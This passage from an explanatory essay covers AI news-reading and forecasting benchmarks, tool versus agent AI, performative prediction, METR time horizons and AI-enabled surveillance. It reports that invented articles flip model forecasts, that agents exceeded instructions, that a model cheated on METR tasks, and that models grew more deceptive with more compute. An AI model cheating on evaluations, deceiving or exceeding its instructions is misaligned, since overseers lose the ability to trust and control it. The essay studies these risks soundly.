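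The reason seems to be that the small models treated coverage of a possibility as evidence that it would happen. Their average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events occurred. Newspapers discuss whether a company will go bankrupt whether or not it later does, so an article that only raises the possibility has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A prompt telling the model to give more weight to past frequencies improved the score to 0.184.

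Invented articles had a much larger effect. One flipped 56% of the forecasts that had been on the other side of 50%, five flipped 74%, and ten flipped 89%. Five balanced articles flipped 30%, so part of the effect came from having more to read. In one case, the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%. The market price implied 9%, and Tether stayed solvent.

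The same text also had almost the same effect on the models whether its label named a major news agency or an obscure site. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by contrast, found that models weighed evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing showed that the claim was true. Both habits are unsafe, because a reader should consider who published a report, but only after confirming that the named publisher actually published it.

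Lu and Zhang tried several defenses. Accepting only well-known publishers worked completely, as long as the publisher's name was genuine. Filtering out text that looked machine-written caught the first set of fakes but missed most of a slightly different set. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median stopped a single fake and roughly halved the effect of five. It also improved the score on ordinary news to 0.222, probably because the model could no longer treat the number of articles as evidence.

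Lu and Zhang's models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and larger models may handle genuine news better. But Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem of false news. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that systems using news and other unstructured evidence may be no more accurate than specialized models, while needing much more computing power.

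### What reading cannot supply

Some facts aren't in any article. In late December 2019, for example, no article gave the Wuhan virus's genome. Articles also often omit where a report came from. If two newspapers quote "a hospital official", the text may not show whether they spoke to the same person, and someone may have to call the newspapers to find out. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* makes the general point that software can't always recover the origins of reports from their text.

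Events without precedent cause a different problem, because Bayes' rule needs a starting probability. In the outbreak example it was 1 in 1,000, and three independent reports raised it to 50%. Starting from 1 in 100, the same reports would give 91%, and from 1 in 10,000 they would give 9%. Past outbreaks of a familiar disease help narrow this range. Halawi and colleagues note that human forecasters can make accurate predictions from few past cases by using subject knowledge and rough estimates, and a language model can attempt the same. BlueDot's staff could compare the Wuhan outbreak with SARS. The first event of its kind has no such comparison, so careful readers of the same three reports could reasonably end up at 9% or 91%.

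## How well present systems forecast events from news

Forecasting is the best available test of how well a system integrates the news, because no article contains the answer yet. A system can summarize election news by repeating one article's conclusion, but to forecast the result it has to weigh articles that disagree, and its forecast can then be checked against the vote. Metaculus (2026), a platform where people and AI systems forecast the same events, points out that developers can't train a model on answers that don't exist yet, and that the questions can keep getting harder as models improve.

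### The Brier score and calibration

Most tests use the Brier score. For *n* yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *n*

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a short proof that forecasters do best on this score by reporting the probability they believe. If the real chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

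Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen, matters to anyone who bases decisions on those probabilities, but it is not enough. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) without reading anything. Another gives 60% to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15 because of better resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. Reading the news should mainly improve resolution.

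### From GPT-4 to the professionals' lead in 2025

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recount that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than always answering 50% in a live tournament in 2023. By 2024, a news-reading system built by Halawi and colleagues had come close to the combined judgment of human forecasters. An ensemble of twelve language models also matched a crowd of 925 people that year, though on only 31 questions, according to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026).

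The best human forecasters were still well ahead of language models in the first results from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting in which lower scores are better. On 200 questions, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) scored 0.096, and members of the public scored about 0.121. The best language models scored 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecasts and 0.136 when they couldn't.

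Metaculus held a contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots in four successive quarters. According to its review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the bots lost by 11.3 and 8.9 points in the second half of 2024, then by 17.7 and 20.0 in the first half of 2025. The margins of error were around ten points, so the bots probably weren't getting worse, but there was no sign that they were catching up.

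### ForecastBench in 2026

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system did best of the three. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 15%. The superforecasters still ranked first on the overall score in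 early July, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models. The typical member of the public, who had once ranked second on the leaderboard, had fallen to 22nd by October 2025.

On the questions from markets and platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time a named AI system had done so. These questions often concern one-off events, and the institute considers them the better test of judgment. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect forecasts give 100. On August 11, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, a difference of about 0.005 in the Brier score after adjusting for the difficulty of each side's questions.

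The adjustment is necessary because the two sides never answered the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that the human figure comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have been settled. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving software with people's forecasts from two years ago. The objection is a good one, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. People now forecast with AI too, and in an experiment with 991 participants, an assistant built on a GPT-4 model made them 24% to 28% more accurate. A superforecaster with today's tools would probably beat the 2024 baseline. The institute itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time,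 and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Comparing published index scores from different dates can also be misleading. In April 2026, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the index's scale, which shifts as the pool of questions becomes harder.

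### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who hadn't been aboard the ship MV Hondius. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

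The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest rewarded whoever was closest to the right answer for longest. That favors software, which can watch every question all summer, while most people don't. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people, but it also placed 33rd against only the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournament wins to exhibition results.

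Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of every individual bot in May 2026. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly extrapolated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AIs would score about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals. The best systems therefore seem about as good as very good human forecasters, but nobody has shown that they can beat a team of the best people on the same questions at the same time.

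### How a test can flatter a model

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so many researchers test models on past events. The model may have read the answer during training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well, so researchers usually ask only about events after the training data end. Li and colleagues asked models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without giving them access to news. On the half that was settled from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. A forecast that gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, scored 0.216. Some of the models had training data that ran past mid-2025, but the one with the earliest cutoff scored best, so memorized answers don't seem to have helped much. General knowledge didn't help much either, which makes access to the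 news more important.

The second problem is that web searches can reveal the outcome even when limited to pages published before the forecast date. A page that previewed a match, for example, may have been rewritten to report the score while keeping its old date. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) measured this effect on 60 settled questions by repeating its original searches after the events with the date filters on. With one search service, the results effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 using those results and 0.224 using pages saved before the events (lower is better), so relying on the date filter would have made the model seem nearly three times as accurate as it was.

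Leaked information probably helped produce an early claim of superhuman forecasting. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. Metaculus noted in its review that the model's searches could have returned pages published after the forecast date, and that the result didn't hold up in an informal check on other questions. The model had also scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before a statistical correction to its probabilities that the crowd's forecasts didn't receive.

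A model can also copy the market's forecast, because ForecastBench shows every participant, including the superforecasters, a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated that submitting that price unchanged would give a Brier Index of about 71. ForecastBench's own baseline models reached 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Of the 527 forecasters with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would count as reliably better if tested alone.

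Forecasters tend to get better (lower) Brier scores on easy questions. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders already consider the outcome nearly certain. The market price scored 0.077 on ForecastBench but 0.176 on the questions Tao and colleagues used, which excluded those with starting prices below 10% or above 90%. Judging a Brier score therefore requires knowing what the market price, or a constant guess, would have scored on the same questions.

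### Three tests against prediction markets

Researchers built several benchmarks in 2026 to avoid these problems. Tao and colleagues started in September with 150 open questions from the markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within two weeks. Every two days they sent queries to four search services and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, the models read the saved pages in order, with duplicates merged and market prices hidden. On the 144 questions that were settled, the market's last price scored 0.176 and the models scored between 0.208 and 0.244, where lower is better. Averaging the models' forecasts still gave a worse score than the market's.

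*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 230 past Polymarket events, most of which had more than two possible outcomes. The models could search 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated up to the day of the forecast. All twelve did better with this research than without it, but still did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546 against the market's 0.498 on a multi-outcome version of the Brier score, in which lower is better and scores run higher than in the two-outcome version.

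AI did better in the third test. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, in nine fields from health to geopolitics. The models could search the live web and an archive of pages captured before that date. A separate model, without access to the question or the answer, checked each web page and withheld any that contained later information. On the 54 questions that prediction markets covered, the three best models scored slightly higher than the market, by at most 2.7 points on the Brier Index.

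Fifty-four questions are too few for a firm conclusion. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an advantage over the market of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 forecasts. In addition, some of the 287 questions were written by people or software that could see the outcomes. Still, the result may reflect a real difference in method. Wang and colleagues used stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and let them choose their own searches, while Tao and colleagues' models could read only material collected under a fixed plan. The models that read the most pages per question also gained the most from research.

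### Why the models fell short

Tao and colleagues found that the models were as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. The models nearly matched the market on ordinary sports bets, and most of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards. An analysis of the worst cases attributed them to missing public information nearly three times as often as to misreading. The ratio is rough because a language model that knew the outcomes classified the cases. In one clear case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The traders had presumably looked at sales trackers or streaming counts, which the news articles didn't contain.

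Other errors were failures of reasoning. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so exceeding 225 would require the canal to run at full capacity. Three of the models still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market's was 6%.

Wang and colleagues found similar mistakes. Several models relied on a specific launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement. Others applied a correct fact to the wrong case, such as one coin's production schedule to a different coin. When all the published box-office forecasts overestimated a film's opening, the models did too. Research moved forecasts from worse than a 50% guess to better on 41 of the 287 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, forecasts were worse than a 50% guess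 with or without research. Research helped little or not at all on geopolitics, perhaps because the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions.

A system that follows the news must also revise its forecasts at the right time. Ye and colleagues' models improved as events unfolded, with their average score (lower is better) falling from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last. Tao and colleagues' models hardly improved as the deadline approached, though two weeks may be too short to show much. Their models kept notes from one forecast to the next, which made the forecasts steadier but could also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank made its September decision, the notes repeatedly emphasized softer inflation, and all four models lowered their estimates of the chance of a rate rise. The market's estimate went up, and the bank raised rates.

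### Forecasts that contradict one another

Integrating the news should produce consistent forecasts, but most systems answer each question separately. A system might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one point and a 45% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, since anyone who wins by at least five points also wins by at least one. Forecasts are also inconsistent when the probabilities of an event and its opposite, or of all the possible winners, don't add up to 100%.

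A program can easily adjust contradictory forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers, but a contradiction doesn't show which forecast should change. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried using the reasoning behind the forecasts to decide. For each question, one model wrote a group of related questions, such as its opposite and some broader versions. GPT-5.1 searched the news and answered each question separately. A smaller model, trained for this task, then read all the answers and reasoning together and revised the answers.

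On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, this reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the smaller model, its improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from comparing reasons. The method works on small groups of questions whose logical relations are known in advance. A system that followed all the world's news would have to find those relations itself, including looser ones such as the link between an outbreak and a port closure.

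### Rare disasters, distant events and unasked questions

The results suggest that, for ordinary questions about the next few months, the same kind of system can read about oil, elections and hantavirus and forecast all of them about as well as skilled people. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

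Errors in forecasting rare disasters, however, barely affect the Brier score. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening next year and a system puts it at 2%. By the formula above, the error adds (0.02 − 0.001)² to the expected score, or about 0.0004. Detecting an advantage fifty times as large takes hundreds of forecasts. Yet the system has overstated the risk twentyfold, and a government that believed it might spend far too much on prevention. The benchmarks also include few such events, since Tao and colleagues dropped markets priced below 10% and Ye and colleagues removed events that the market priced as nearly certain.

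AI systems' long-range forecasts are also mostly untested. The Metaculus Cup covers events up to about four months ahead, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to score their forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in long-range forecasting.

Decision makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how many people would fall ill if a city closed its schools and how many if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasts. They wouldn't guess whether it was already better at them than an average smart person, but they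 thought it was still worse than the top superforecasters.

All of these tests also tell the system what to forecast. In December 2019, nobody had posted a question about a new coronavirus in Wuhan, and the hard part was noticing that there was something to ask. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions and assign probabilities to the answers. He is describing his own industry's products, but Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives the claim some support, because software wrote most of its questions. The software did this by searching calendars and news for pending events, such as earnings reports, elections and drug approvals, which are easier to find this way than a new disease that no calendar lists.

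## From answering questions to acting on what is read

The systems in these forecasting tests only answer questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI confined to this role an "oracle". Some systems also carry out commands, one at a time. An agent pursues a goal and chooses its own actions.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a strike has closed a port, and an importer has three ships heading there. An oracle can summarize the report, or advise the importer to send the ships elsewhere and buy extra stock before prices rise. A system that carries out single commands might book one ship into another port when the importer tells it to, and then stop. An agent with the goal of keeping the importer's warehouses full would find the report, reroute all three ships and buy the stock, possibly before the importer knew about the strike.

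All of these systems can use the same reasoning. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most improve some measure, such as travel time. The tool then displays that action, while the agent takes it. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky considered tools much safer because Google Maps, for example, has no goal it could serve by tricking the driver. But if only the last step differs, a programmer can turn the importer's oracle into an agent by connecting it to a booking system.

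### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern expects people to keep making that connection, partly because it saves time. Under Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose the importer's software takes ten minutes to read the news and plan new routes, and a manager takes fifty minutes to approve them. Instant software would cut the hour to fifty minutes, but dropping the approval would cut it to ten, and a rival who had dropped it would get the last free berths.

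Agents should also be more profitable, because customers want the goods in the warehouse and accept advice only when they can't get that. People also contribute less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computers did most of the playing. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as a misclick.

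The least obvious part of the argument is that acting produces better information. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An agent reading about the port could ask another port for a berth, or call the harbor office, and learn from the reply whether the strike was real. In Wuhan, a reporter had to make that kind of call before the leaked notices became news.

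Gwern adds a short proof that an agent never has to do worse than a tool, because it can always choose only to answer. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which current systems are weak at. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a single invented article reversed most of the opposing forecasts. If an agent had bought a warehouse of stock because of that article, revising its answer would not undo the purchase.

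The argument about information is also a weaker case for letting software act than it seems. Many of Gwern's examples involve a program choosing what to read, how long to compute or which examples to learn from, which it can do without permission to spend money or steer ships. An importer could let the software search freely and still approve every purchase, or let it rebook berths up to a fixed sum. The case for giving it control of spending rests mainly on speed and profit.

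Those may be enough. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, points out that AI companies are building agents deliberately because users want them and they make business sense. *Tools want to become agents* describes a less deliberate route. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so its honest advice to the importer might be to put it in charge. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow this down, and the agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 gave companies more reason to hesitate.

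### A proposal for AI that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful AI without goals, called a "Scientist AI". Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the importer asked whether the port would reopen within two weeks, the system would give a probability and its reasons. If asked, it would justify each reason in more detail. Its training would reward it for explaining what people write and do, whereas current language models learn partly by imitating and pleasing people.

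Bengio and colleagues argue that this would also make the system safer as it grew. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. But the proposal is a research plan, and the argument depends on the training working as intended.

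They don't expect everyone to give up agents. A Scientist AI could help human scientists, help researchers build smarter AI more safely, or act as a guardrail for agents. If the importer's agent decided to buy all the infant formula in the region, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the purchase would cause serious harm. The software would block the purchase if that probability exceeded a limit people had set. Because the check is also automatic, the importer would keep most of the speed that Gwern considers decisive.

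Someone would still have to define harm for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody can specify the difference between right and wrong behavior without listing every case, which they use to explain why giving an agent a goal is so dangerous. The same difficulty applies to a list of harms, although a guardrail that misses one harmful purchase is probably less dangerous than an agent that looks for loopholes.

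A system that only answers questions can also change the world through the people who follow its answers. An online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"?*, describes a hypothetical AI that has to eliminate a disease and writes a report so terrifying that the patient kills himself. His death eliminates the disease, so the AI has met its goal. One reply is that a tool would find the answer first and decide separately how to present it, so it wouldn't choose words for their effect on the reader.

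That reply deals with manipulation, but honest answers also affect what happens. Gwern notes that when drivers using Google Maps each take the route that looks best for them, traffic can get worse for everyone. Likewise, if every importer's oracle recommends the same alternative port, that port will jam.

### How a warning changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. A bank might judge a borrower risky and charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Normally, developers assume that a model's predictions have no effect on the data they will use to judge it. Here they do. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results when people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average error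 on those outcomes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on one outcome *Z*. A model is stable if no other model would have predicted the outcomes it brought about any better. In symbols, θ* is stable when it is the θ that minimizes

average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on the outcomes it helps bring about gives the same model back. A different model might still have lower performative risk, by bringing about outcomes that are easier to predict.

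A forecast of a single event shows how this works. After the port closes, a system publishes a probability *p* that shops will run out of cooking oil. Suppose the real chance is 10% if the forecast is 0%, and rises by 7.5 percentage points for every 10 points in the forecast, because people stock up:

chance of a shortage = 0.10 + 0.75*p*

The system learned from a time when nobody read its forecasts, so it starts by forecasting a 10% chance. People react to the forecast, and the real chance rises to 17.5%. After retraining, the system forecasts 17.5%, and the real chance rises to about 23%. The forecasts keep climbing until they reach 40%, where the forecast matches the real chance.

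Now suppose that the system warns of an outbreak, and that a stronger warning leads to more precautions:

chance of an outbreak = 0.60 − 0.50*p*

The model first predicts 60%, which lowers the real chance to 30%. After retraining, it predicts 30%, people relax, and the chance rises to 45%. The next values are 37.5% and about 41%, and the sequence also settles at 40%.

At that point both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Yet publishing them has quadrupled the risk of a shortage and cut the risk of an outbreak by a third, and nobody could tell that from the calibration. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes a similar but more general point by constructing predictors that shape events while their predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

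The Brier score, where lower is better, gives even stranger results:

| Published forecast | Chance of a shortage | Expected Brier score | Chance of an outbreak | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.90 |

A system trained to minimize its score would do best by keeping quiet about the shortage. Announcing that a shortage was certain, and so causing one, would also score better than giving the honest forecast of 40%. With the outbreak, a warning of 100% would prevent the most illness, as long as people kept believing it, but it would make the system look like a terrible forecaster.

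Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down when the error measure is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and that it can fail to settle otherwise. If the chance of an outbreak were 90% minus the forecast, for example, a forecast of 80% would produce a chance of 10%, a forecast of 10% would produce a chance of 80%, and the forecasts would alternate between the two forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) obtains stability under much weaker conditions, using methods that keep updating a model so that its total error stays close to that of the best fixed model. Even a stable forecast can still lead people to empty the shops.

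To remedy this, Bengio and colleagues propose having the Scientist AI predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. It would then predict a 10% chance of the shortage and a 60% chance of the outbreak, and would have no incentive to cause either. The 60% figure would be useful to a health ministry, which wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. But publishing the figure changes the real chance, so later events no longer test the prediction directly. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a second copy of the system to withhold forecasts likely to do harm, for instance by swaying an election. Withholding forecasts also has consequences, and in this example it would leave the chance of an outbreak at 60%.

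An agent would speed up the cycle. People take time to read a forecast and go to the shops, but an agent can buy the cooking oil as soon as it reads the forecast, and its purchases become part of the next day's news. Trading systems already affect prices by acting on news this quickly.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how much agents can do without help. It gives them software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and has skilled people do most of the same tasks to see how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

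chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

GPT-5 (August 2025) had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's account from early 2026, describes a median prediction of 24 hours for the end of the year, made shortly before Opus 4.6 reached half that. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

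The interval is wide because only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Cheating also makes the figures harder to interpret. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

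The trend is more dependable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time, recently about four months, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

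An importer would want much better odds than 50%. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) gives Mythos Preview a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that makes *k* equal to 1 in the formula, so the model would have a 99% chance of success on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more short tasks.

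METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and results that software can check, while real work often depends on other people and on background knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was rapid, but the October rates suggest a 50% horizon of only two or three hours.

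Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He acknowledges that part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might finish up to ten times faster. But projections based on METR's chart are more than thirty times his figure for either company, so the difference in measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

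METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new evaluations on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, which is worrying for a system that has to decide which of two conflicting reports to believe.

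None of these tests covers shipping, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. OpenAI's figures vary widely even within AI research. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If shipping is similar, an agent would be much better at noticing that the port had closed than at rerouting the ships.

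## Surveillance, persuasion and trading on the news

Some uses of a system that reads everything require very little action afterward. A secret police force already has officers to make arrests, a political campaign only has to send a message, and a trader who understands a headline first only has to place an order. So these uses could spread well before AI agents can reliably carry out harder tasks, such as rerouting ships.

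### From mass surveillance to mass spying

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could review. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million, plus even more part-time informants. If all the staff had listened to recordings for eight hours a day, they could have covered less than three minutes a day for each citizen.

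The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy hides a microphone and reports what they said. Phones and credit cards made mass surveillance cheap, because computers can easily sort locations and purchases. Speech is unstructured, so a person still had to listen to it and work out what it meant. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit and lead to mass spying.

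Governments can also search stored records without a particular suspect in mind. With location data alone, they can look for pairs of phones that moved toward each other, stopped transmitting for an hour and then moved apart, which suggests a secret meeting. With the contents of conversations, they could ask who told a person to do something. They could also map an organization by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing whom those people pass them on to. Schneier accepts that the technology sometimes makes mistakes, but points out that people do too, and that the technology, unlike a human analyst, can be copied a million times.

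In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a government using AI to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. The AI would read billions of conversations, detect disloyalty forming in a group and help suppress it before it grew. Amodei assumes an AI powerful enough to break into almost any computer, so he is describing future systems. But he notes that China already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs.

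Errors would limit such a system less than one might hope. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting against the government, and the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Police who have to prove their cases in court could do little with that list, but police who can detain people on suspicion could use all of it.

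Schneier notes that people also censor themselves when they know they are being watched. This helps a government that wants silence, but it makes their messages worse evidence of what they think. The government would also have trouble checking its software, since someone flagged for a hidden opinion will usually deny it whether or not the software is right.

### The American dispute over bulk data

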